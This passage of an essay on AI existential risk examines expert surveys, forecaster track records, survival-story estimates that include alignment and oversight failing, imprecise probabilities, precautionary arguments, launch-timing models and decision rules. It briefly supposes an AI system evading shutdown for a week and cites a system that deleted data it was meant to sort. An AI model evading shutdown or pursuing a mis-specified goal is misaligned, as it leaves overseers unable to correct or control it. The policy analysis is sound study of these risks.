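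The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up the next spring, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI tried to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from different views of how the world works in general.

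Those figures are out of date, because the systems that people had in mind in 2022 were far weaker than today's. The closest recent equivalent is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a threshold short of extinction.

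| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no date | 10% |
| AI experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
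| AI experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

The 2022 tournament also included the question about 10% of the population. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, so there's little sign that experts have since become more alarmed about this outcome. However, the two panels had different members, and the later one gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress.

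Individual researchers have given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years. Irving gave no date, and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so averaging their figures with those in the table would be a mistake.

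Medians also don't show how much people disagree. In the December 2024 survey, about half of the researchers put the danger at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. But someone can think there's a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about frauds she expects next week. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that other concerns came first.

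Narayanan and Kapoor suspect most of these estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that were already worried about extinction. Later estimates may also drift toward those already published. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the survey question. The models have presumably learned from text that discusses the human surveys, so the result does not add 241 independent opinions in favour of 10%.

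The two critics mention in a footnote that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger. They set these aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom must justify their own numbers. That may be fair in a debate, but it's a poor way to estimate a probability. Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, anyone who lowers the estimates to correct for selection bias must also look for reasons to raise them.

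### Can a track record show whom to trust?

People often trust a weather forecaster without understanding her methods, because they can check how often she was right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can't judge forecasters of rare catastrophes this way.

Two forecasters, F and G, each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The essay's question is how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score.

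The number of forecasts needed to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so someone who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22. A higher score is better. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detection would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, and they conclude that nobody could ever detect such a forecaster.

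Those numbers are so large because F and G are answering different questions. F's advantage is tiny, so it is hard to detect when either forecaster may, by luck, face more predictable events. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts 99% of the time, and most of the luck cancels out. The essay doesn't work out this case, so the following calculation isn't Narayanan and Kapoor's.

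Call G's lowest forecast ε, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only when an event's true probability p is below ε. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it does happen, F falls behind by ln(ε/p), because he gave it less chance than G did. F's average gain on such a question is therefore about:

(ε − p) − p × ln(ε/p)

F's average lead over all the questions, including the 99% on which it gains nothing, is ε²/4 per question. The variance of that lead comes almost entirely from the few unlikely events that happen. It equals the average of p × (ln(ε/p))², which is also about ε²/4, so the standard deviation is about ε/2.

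After N questions, F's expected lead is N × ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so:

√N × ε/2 = 1.645, which gives N ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score gives about 81,000 questions by the same method. About 1,080 of the 108,000 questions concern events with a probability below 1%, and only five or six of those events would happen on average. With so few events, the normal distribution used to get 1.645 is a rough approximation, and the exact number of questions is somewhat higher. It is still on the order of a hundred thousand, about a thousandth of a hundred million. Testers could also ask only the thousand or so questions about unlikely events, since F and G agree on the rest.

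Serious exaggeration is even easier to detect, for the same reason that a large drug trial with no bad reactions can rule out a high rate of them. If G assigns a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chances are one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If his estimates were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result.

It is possible to detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers, but much of Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds. Few people have made even a thousand forecasts about unlikely events. Real forecasters don't know the true probabilities and make other mistakes, which would hide small differences. To judge between a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 and one who says 1 in a million, we'd need about 30,000 independent questions, even if none of the events happened. And a good record on bank failures or earthquakes might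 not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we wouldn't believe someone famous for predicting elections if she announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about forecasters who are unsure of their own estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Scoring rules encourage her to report the mean, about 3.4%, though the middle value is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value might be closer to what we mean by her real belief. But an official deciding whether to act needs the mean. If a man will be shot at with one of three guns, picked at random, and their chances of going off are 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, his chance of being shot is about 3.4%.

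### Replies in defence of estimates

Tokson thinks experts have some basis for their estimates. No single event resembles extinction by AI, but he argues that each step toward it has precedents. AI already beats people at chess, Go and many narrower tasks. Developers have built systems that pursued the wrong goal, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead because that was quicker. Humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species to extinction. A forecaster can use these cases to estimate a probability for each step and then multiply the results.

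The precedents are a good answer to anyone who thinks there is nothing to reason from, but they don't make the estimates reliable, because somebody still has to turn them into numbers. Freitas Groff's figures also came from humanity's effect on other species, and they ranged from almost zero to 50%. Tokson accepts that the estimates are rough but thinks governments may act on them, partly because he favours maximin when a catastrophe is possible.

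Some professional forecasters also defend numerical estimates on the grounds that people who refuse to give numbers will make estimates anyway and be harder to hold to them. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Although they criticise such estimates, they too rely on numbers when they remark that hers is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of around 0.015%.

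People who state a probability also commit themselves to revising it when evidence arrives. Suppose one official puts the danger at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. They agree that an AI system evading shutdown for a week would be twenty times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If that happens, the first official should move to about 2% and the second to about 69%. If they had only said "unlikely" and "worrying", either could keep using the same word, and nobody could show that they had ignored the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor might partly accept this defence of numerical estimates, since they want forecasters to publish their reasoning. But estimates that make people accountable may still be too inaccurate to base a law on.

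The strongest reply is that unreliable estimates don't show that the danger is small. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, it's hard to see how anyone could justify one of 0.01%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If we know too little to say how dangerous AI is, we may also know too little to say that restrictions would increase the risk.

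But ignorance isn't a reason for a high estimate either. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a massive eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Someone who has no idea how AI could cause extinction shouldn't choose 5% or zero out of modesty. She needs reasons for her estimate, and a good way to find them is to break the question into parts.

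### Building an estimate from survival stories

Most arguments about AI catastrophe start with a story about how it might happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start instead with the ways in which humanity might survive. These three philosophers find four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
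- *Alignment*: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- *Oversight*: some systems do have destructive goals, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. The table gives four of the paper's examples. Each percentage is the chance that a story comes true if the ones above it have failed.

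| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.61% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each story, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Moderate disagreements about several things can therefore lead people to extremely different estimates, which helps explain the spread in the surveys. Changing one answer can also greatly change the moderate optimist's estimate. If she becomes 90% confident in alignment, it falls from 6.25% to 1.25%.

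Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of catastrophe is probably at least 5%. To arrive at a lower figure, someone who sees an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will occur must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if neither did. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers inappropriate because each story faces serious difficulties. For example, a ban would have to hold for thousands of years, despite strong incentives for countries and companies to break it.

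Their conclusion covers more than most of the surveys do. They consider the next few thousand years, and their definition of destruction includes humans surviving but losing the ability to make meaningful choices. A critic could accept their 5% and still think the chance of extinction this century is well below 1%. She could also add a fifth survival story. If it had an even chance of success, the moderate optimist's estimate would halve.

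Multiplying can also make the estimate too low if people treat the stories as independent. titotal gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages, which comes to about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the later ones should go up. Similarly, if companies race so recklessly that alignment fails, they are probably neglecting oversight too. If the moderate optimist therefore lowers the chance that oversight works to 20%, her overall estimate rises from 6.25% to 10%.

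Even if its total is not trustworthy, the model can help an official estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk. Suppose she thinks oversight has a 50% chance of working if everything else fails, and that a new inspection scheme would raise this to 60%. Oversight's chance of failing drops from 50% to 40%, so the chance of destruction falls by a fifth. It goes from 6.25% to 5% for the moderate optimist, and from about 36% to 29% for someone who gives each of the other three stories only a 10% chance. People who disagree widely about how likely disaster is might still agree about what share of the danger a measure would remove, which is the e in the threshold formula.

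Researchers could more often ask experts how much precautions would reduce the risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things carried on as usual, but only five if people took pragmatic precautions. The study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures have little to do with extinction, but the comparison shows how much the experts expected the precautions to help.

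A single estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe may also depend on a guess about future policy. As another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, if we were sure we could deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an asteroid killing us all would be nearly zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. If a forecaster says 1% because he expects governments to regulate AI strictly, officials can't use that estimate to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

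### A range instead of a number

When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, a person can use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. On this view, someone who has seen a coin land heads in half of a thousand tosses should put the chance of heads at about 50%. Someone who has just found a strangely bent coin might say "between 20% and 80%", because saying "50%" would hide how little she knows.

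Giving each survival story a range of probabilities produces a range for the probability of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four stories between a 5% and a 25% chance. If each has a 25% chance, the chance of destruction is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%. (The paper gives 24%, apparently by mistake.) If each has a 5% chance, it is about 81%.

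An official can check a measure against the whole range of estimates. She should adopt it if it's worthwhile at every probability in the range, and reject it if it's worthwhile at none of them. Suppose the range runs from the sceptics' 0.12% to the worried group's 20%. In earlier examples with invented costs, the lowest probability at which a measure was worthwhile was 0.001% for a research programme, 2% for a halt to training new frontier models, and 25% for a safety scheme that delayed new medicines. She should fund the research, because even the sceptics' estimate is more than a hundred times the threshold. She should reject the scheme that delays medicines, because even the worried group's estimate is below the threshold. The range doesn't settle whether she should adopt the halt, which is worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.12%.

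This is a reasonable middle position between trusting a single number and ignoring the numbers, and it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is strict, because it rules out any policy that would do no good if the lowest estimate were correct. The reader who questioned their confidence about restrictions also asked whether policies should have to be helpful if the risk is high. A precaution can be worth taking even if it helps only when the danger is real, just as a fire door is worth installing even though it is a nuisance on every day without a fire.

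Whoever chooses the ends of a range may choose them to get a particular result. An official could extend her range down to one in a trillion to avoid approving any expensive precaution, or up to 99% to keep almost every precaution open. Each end therefore needs an argument, just as a single estimate would.

Using a range of probabilities can also lead people to turn down a sure gain. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%. One bet pays her £15 if it stays dry and costs her £10 if it rains. At 80%, she expects to lose £5, so she may refuse it. Another bet pays her £15 if it rains and costs her £10 if it stays dry. At 10%, she expects to lose £7.50, so she may refuse that too. But taking both would have earned her £5 whatever the weather. Someone who used any single probability would have accepted at least one of them.

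She can avoid this mistake by considering the two bets together, and governments can likewise consider their precautions as a package. Even then, a measure like the halt looks wise at one end of the range and foolish at the other, so to decide on it they need either better evidence or a rule for choosing without it.

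## Does precaution also count against restricting AI?

A halt to training frontier models could cause the sort of catastrophe that its supporters want to prevent, either by giving the lead to a country that skips safety tests or by starting a war over who was cheating. Opponents of a halt can therefore use the precautionary principle too. Nobody has proved that a halt would be disastrous, but by the supporters' own reasoning, lack of proof doesn't justify ignoring the danger.

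### A principle that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this point into a general objection. A strong precautionary principle tells officials to stop anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it's safe. But regulation might cause serious harm too. Banning an insecticide may spread malaria, and closing nuclear plants may lead people to burn more coal. The principle then forbids officials both to allow the insecticide and to ban it. Sunstein therefore objects that the principle gives no guidance, rather than that it is too cautious. He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the vivid ones.

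In 2002, the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm made a similar argument about medicine, which they called the paradox of precaution. If doctors hold back a new treatment because it might be dangerous, patients it would have saved will die. The delay is itself a harm, so a principle that requires us to prevent harm rules out both using the treatment and holding it back.

These objections succeed against the versions of the principle they target, but not against the weak version in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Harris and Holm called their version fairly weak, but it demands more than either the Rio or the Wingspread wording. It requires measures that remove any possibility of harm, such as a ban, even when the harm is unlikely and the evidence for it is weak. Principle 15 mentions only cost-effective measures, and a delay that kills more patients than it saves isn't cost-effective.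 Nor does the weak version lead to a paradox, because it only rules out dismissing a danger as unproven. A minister can't dismiss either the danger from AI or the danger from a ban on those grounds, so she still has to compare them.

Steel defends stronger versions of the precautionary principle by requiring consistency, meaning that the principle must not rule out a precaution it also recommends. Officials therefore cannot act on every harm that nobody can rule out, because the precaution itself might cause such a harm. This requirement deals well with far-fetched objections. Suppose officials act only on harms with a known mechanism and some evidence that it works, and they want developers to test whether models help amateurs make viruses. A critic objects that the tests might delay a model that would have prevented a nuclear war. The objection fails without evidence for that chain of events,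 so the officials can require the tests.

The requirement is less helpful when there is good evidence for both dangers. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky proposes enforcing a shutdown with air strikes on data centres if necessary, and wants nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. The ways an air strike can start a war are well understood, so the principle that recommends the shutdown could also forbid it. Officials could raise the standard of evidence until one of the dangers no longer qualified, but they could get whichever answer they wanted by choosing where to stop. They would do better to look for a remedy without air strikes. If there isn't one, they have to weigh the two catastrophes against each other.

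### When the cure can also be a catastrophe

As before, p is the probability of an AI catastrophe and e the fraction of it that a restriction averts. Let q be the probability that the restriction causes an equally bad catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Without the restriction, the danger is p. With it, the danger is p − pe + q. So the restriction helps only if:

p × e > q

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (p), a restriction would cut that chance by a fifth (e = 0.2), and the restriction has some chance (q) of causing an equally bad catastrophe itself. The restriction lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, so a q of 1% cancels the gain. If q is 0.4%, the total risk falls from 5% to 4.4%, and if q is 3%, it rises to 7%. If the catastrophe that the restriction might cause is only a tenth as bad, q counts for a tenth as much.

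People who disagree about p will therefore disagree about which restrictions are too dangerous. Someone who thinks a shutdown would halve the danger can accept a q of up to 45% if they put p at 90%, but only up to 2.5% if they put p at 5%. A high estimate of p may be why Yudkowsky is willing to risk a nuclear exchange.

The restriction's ordinary costs still count. With C as those costs and L as the loss from a catastrophe, the bar from the earlier formula becomes:

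p > (C/L + q) / e

When C was 1, L was 1,000 and e was 0.2, the bar was 0.5%. Adding a q of 0.5% raises it to 3%. But q is as hard to estimate as p, because nobody has enforced a worldwide ban on AI.

### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, proposed a rival rule called the proactionary principle. He considers the freedom to innovate highly valuable, and perhaps critical, to humanity. He wants officials who are considering a restriction to judge the risks by the available science rather than by public opinion, and to count the harm the restriction would do, including lost opportunities. He also wants them to favour measures that are proportionate and have a high expected value. He argues that hardly anyone understood how useful the most useful technologies would be when people invented them.

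Much of this is compatible with moderate precaution. The European Commission also calls for proportionate measures, and Principle 15 calls for cost-effective ones. But More would put the burden of proof on people who want a restriction, while Munthe's harsher precaution would put it on the innovator. If nobody can show whether a new model is dangerous, the company can release it under More's rule but not under Munthe's.

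More's preference makes sense for inventions whose faults we can discover and correct. If a kitchen gadget is faulty, buyers can return it and the maker can improve the next one. But the preference is a poor rule for an experiment that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake or to enjoy the freedom to innovate. It can also reduce the freedom it is meant to protect, since a disaster caused by unregulated AI might frighten governments into banning far more than they otherwise would have.

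### People who die waiting

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*). Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure diseases and even reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses surgery is still in danger from the heart condition.

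At that rate, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the eight billion alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, delaying it by a year is worth it for people alive today only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If it would have saved only a tenth of them, perhaps because new treatments take years to reach patients, the threshold falls to 0.08 points. Governments might lower the threshold further by restricting the most general models and leaving specialised medical systems alone.

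Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that dying people would have better odds if they had their brains preserved. That isn't much comfort, since nobody has ever revived a preserved brain. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a possible cure. Many might refuse, and Bostrom's calculation of expected lifespans doesn't account for that.

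His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone's yearly chance of dying fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

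That figure depends heavily on what superintelligence would achieve and on how much people value years far in the future. The last three rows of the table show the results of the same method under other assumptions.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Other assumptions | Risk at which launching breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years | People value each year 3% less than the one before | 44% |
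| 60 years | None | 33% |
| 60 years | Life is also twice as good | 67% |

Discounting makes such a difference because it reduces the gain from a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of only about 33 years, compared with about 18 for the present 40 years.

The 97% is only the point at which average lifespan stops rising. A person could reasonably refuse a gamble that would almost certainly kill her and her children this year, even if it offered a small chance of living for centuries. The statistician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing toward superintelligence at a time when he fears AI will kill him before he turns 65. But Bostrom warns in his opening note to the online version that the best timeline also depends on factors he left out,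 and he set aside the perspective that gives weight to future generations.

### How long to wait, and for whose sake

Bostrom also considers delaying a launch while safety research makes it less dangerous. The best delay is longest when this research makes slow progress, but enough to justify waiting. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If the danger falls by 10% of its current level each year, his assumptions about life expectancy imply a wait of about nine years, until the danger is down to 19%. If it falls by 90% a year, they imply a wait of about 20 months. If it falls by only 1% a year, they imply launching at once, because waiting reduces the danger too little to make up for the deaths that occur during the delay.

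*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calculates when to launch AI if the goal is humanity's survival rather than what is best for the people now alive. It assumes the same 10% yearly improvement in safety and a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining danger from AI but exposes humanity to that 0.1%, so waiting improves humanity's chances until the danger from AI falls to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes nearly 38 years, by which time about 60% of the people in Bostrom's model would have died. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is going can therefore disagree by almost three decades about when to launch.

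The economist Charles Jones studies a similar trade-off between extinction and prosperity in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to use it. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

A version with round numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Another year of AI gains them 10% of a year's consumption in every later year, but the 1% risk of losing each of those years is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so they should continue. As they get richer, though, money matters less to them compared with staying alive. Once they value a year of life at ten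 times their yearly consumption, the expected loss reaches 10% and they should stop.

If every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, they reach that point after 40 years, with a 33% risk of extinction along the way. If each doubling helps only half as much as the one before, they reach it after about four and a half years, with a 4.4% risk. The second assumption seems more realistic for people in rich countries, who already have enough to eat. But Bostrom notes that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI also lowers ordinary death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does.

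In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases where pausing was the best choice. A single assumption or bug can easily change these models' results, which matters for anyone using them to set policy.

### A less careful rival

Bostrom often prefers to develop very capable AI quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. But Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone would leak or steal it, as Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Pausing at that stage could therefore let the system reach people who wouldn't pause.

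Christiano still wants to slow down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He would pause work on better frontier algorithms now, until developers have the security to protect what they build. If he's right about theft, it makes sense to pause before developers have anything so valuable to steal.

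A rival may also catch up without stealing anything. Suppose a careful country has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds the most powerful AI first, and a careless one has a 15% chance. The careful country has an 80% chance of being first, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 7%. It then adopts safety rules that lower its risk to 3% but slow it down. If its chance of being first falls to 70%, the overall risk drops to 6.6%. If its chance falls to 50%, the overall risk rises to 9%. The rules make the world safer only if the country's chance of being first stays above two in three.

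This is a strong objection to a country restricting itself heavily while its rivals catch up. It's much weaker against safety tests that take a few weeks, or against an agreement that binds the rival too. The careful country can also offer to accept restrictions if its rival does the same, and a rival that believes it is behind may prefer a pause to a race it expects to lose. There is a real chance that a government would break such an agreement, and that chance belongs in the estimate of q.

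### Who polices the ban?

An agreement that binds everyone needs someone to enforce it. Governments could begin by tracking the advanced chips used to train frontier models. Those chips are expensive, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors might not need to watch many people. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better AI algorithms, which a few people can begin without advanced chips. To stop that, a government would have to monitor the researchers themselves. It would also have to keep doing so, because better algorithms might one day let a small group train a dangerous model on ordinary computers.

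Officials could also abuse a power to ban models. In June 2026, Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, welcomed the US government's ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he concedes that the government acted from bad motives and handled the ban "like a clown show", but he values the precedent. Prakash Narayanan, who interviewed him on a livestream, called such unstructured regulation a small tyranny that looks selective and almost vengeful.

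Narayanan has the better argument. A government that can ban a model for bad reasons can also ban its critics' models and spare its friends', which wouldn't make anyone safer. If it then used the remaining AI to keep itself in power permanently, that could be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, even if everybody survived. Supporters of restrictions can reply that leaving AI unregulated may also concentrate power, in whichever company gets furthest ahead. That's a good reason to regulate, but also to make the government publish its reasons for each restriction and allow appeals, protections that people held under the Bail Reform Act get.

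### Chalk for a climber who will fall

Safety work itself might be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and wants chalk for her hands. The chalk would help her climb higher, but she would still fall, and from a height that might kill her, so we shouldn't give it to her.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" argues that safety measures for AI may be like chalk for a rock climber who is certain to fall. The chalk helps the climber get higher, which makes the fall worse. The paper defines a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. If such a failure is certain, if failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and if safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, then safety measures make things worse. The paper presents this argument as a puzzle, but considers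 it hard to escape.

Suppose that without safety work, the first failure would kill 20,000 people, but with it, a stronger system would fail later and kill two million. If both failures are certain, the safety work leads to 1,980,000 more deaths. It would have to lower the chance of the later failure to 1% just to keep expected deaths the same. An optimist has to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while doing damage requires no precision. Even if AI helps with defence as much as with attack, attack may outpace defence for a while, and a short lapse could be enough to cause a disaster.

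The argument depends mostly on the premise that a failure is certain, which is hard to accept for every kind of safety measure. If good safety work has a decent chance of preventing such a failure altogether, abandoning that work could be a terrible mistake. People can also learn from failures that kill nobody, as investigators did from the break-in at Hugging Face, so they needn't let a deadly one happen early to learn from it.

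The argument doesn't count against every restriction. Limiting how powerful models may become is more like telling the climber to come down than handing her chalk. If Cappelen and colleagues are right, governments have more reason to impose such a limit and less reason to rely on safety research that lets companies keep building stronger systems.

### Can we get the benefits later?

Supporters of restrictions often answer all these worries by saying that people can recover from a delay in AI's benefits, but not from extinction. If a government pauses AI for ten years unnecessarily, people can still build it afterward, whereas no one could correct the mistake of allowing a company to build AI that kills everyone. This is a good reason to treat the two mistakes differently, but it has exceptions.

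One risk of restricting AI is that a pause might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress in AI has depended on rapidly growing investment, which would be difficult to restart once investors lost confidence. A pause would therefore probably turn into an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. The post warns that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and treats never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk.

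That's true of everyone alive today, but it isn't extinction, because their children and grandchildren would carry on. The post also accepts that computers would keep getting cheaper during a pause, which should make it easier to start again. AI research has already recovered from winters in the 1970s and around 1990. A permanent halt is possible, especially if governments build institutions whose staff depend on keeping it in place, but a fall in investment isn't enough to show it's likely. A rival who ignored the pause would also keep developing the technology, so critics can't rely equally on the worry about rivals and the worry about a permanent halt.

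The people who die during the delay are a clearer exception. If a cure for a woman's cancer arrives two years after she dies of it, it can't help her, and her death is as irreversible as any other. Supporters of a restriction can still argue that it prevents more deaths than it causes, but they shouldn't call the deaths from delay recoverable.

The claim also fails if something else destroys humanity during the pause, such as an engineered pandemic that better AI would have stopped, or if a government uses the pause to make its power permanent. A delay might lead to either outcome, and it would then do more than postpone AI's benefits.

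How much these exceptions matter depends on whose losses we count. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, delaying the benefits by a year loses about a millionth of its future, so for future generations the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction from AI by at least one in a million. If superintelligence would also have removed the 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the delay has to lower the danger by about 0.1 percentage points. For people alive today, the figure was 0.8 points if superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies during the year. A pause that lowers the danger by half a point would therefore benefit humanity over the long run but leave people alive today worse off.

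## Which decision rule fits when the probabilities are unknown?

An official who can say only that the danger from AI is between 0.12% and 20% may find that a halt is wise at the top of that range and foolish at the bottom. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, some of which ignore probabilities while others use a whole range of them. People who agree about the facts can still arrive at opposite policies on AI if they use different rules.

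### One table, three rules

A government can let AI companies continue as they are, require safeguards such as testing and better security, or halt the training of new frontier models. Nobody knows whether the models will pose no danger, a danger that safeguards would remove, or a danger so great that only a halt would prevent a catastrophe. The numbers in the table are invented. Life without new frontier models is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000.

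| State of the world | Continue | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Safeguards suffice | −1,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Only halting works | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

Under maximin, the official looks only at the worst result of each option. That's −1,000 for continuing, −1,000 for safeguards and 0 for a halt, so she halts. She has to rank the results, but she doesn't need to know how far apart they are. If safeguards were worth 90,000 in a safe world instead of 90, she would still halt.

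Minimax regret depends on the distances between results. Her regret is the difference between the result she gets and the best result she could have had in the same state. For example, if she halts and there is no danger, she gets 0 when she could have had 100, so her regret is 100.

| Regret | Continue | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Safeguards suffice | 1,080 | 0 | 80 |
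| Only halting works | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 1,080 | 1,000 | 100 |

A halt has the smallest maximum regret, so she halts under this rule too.

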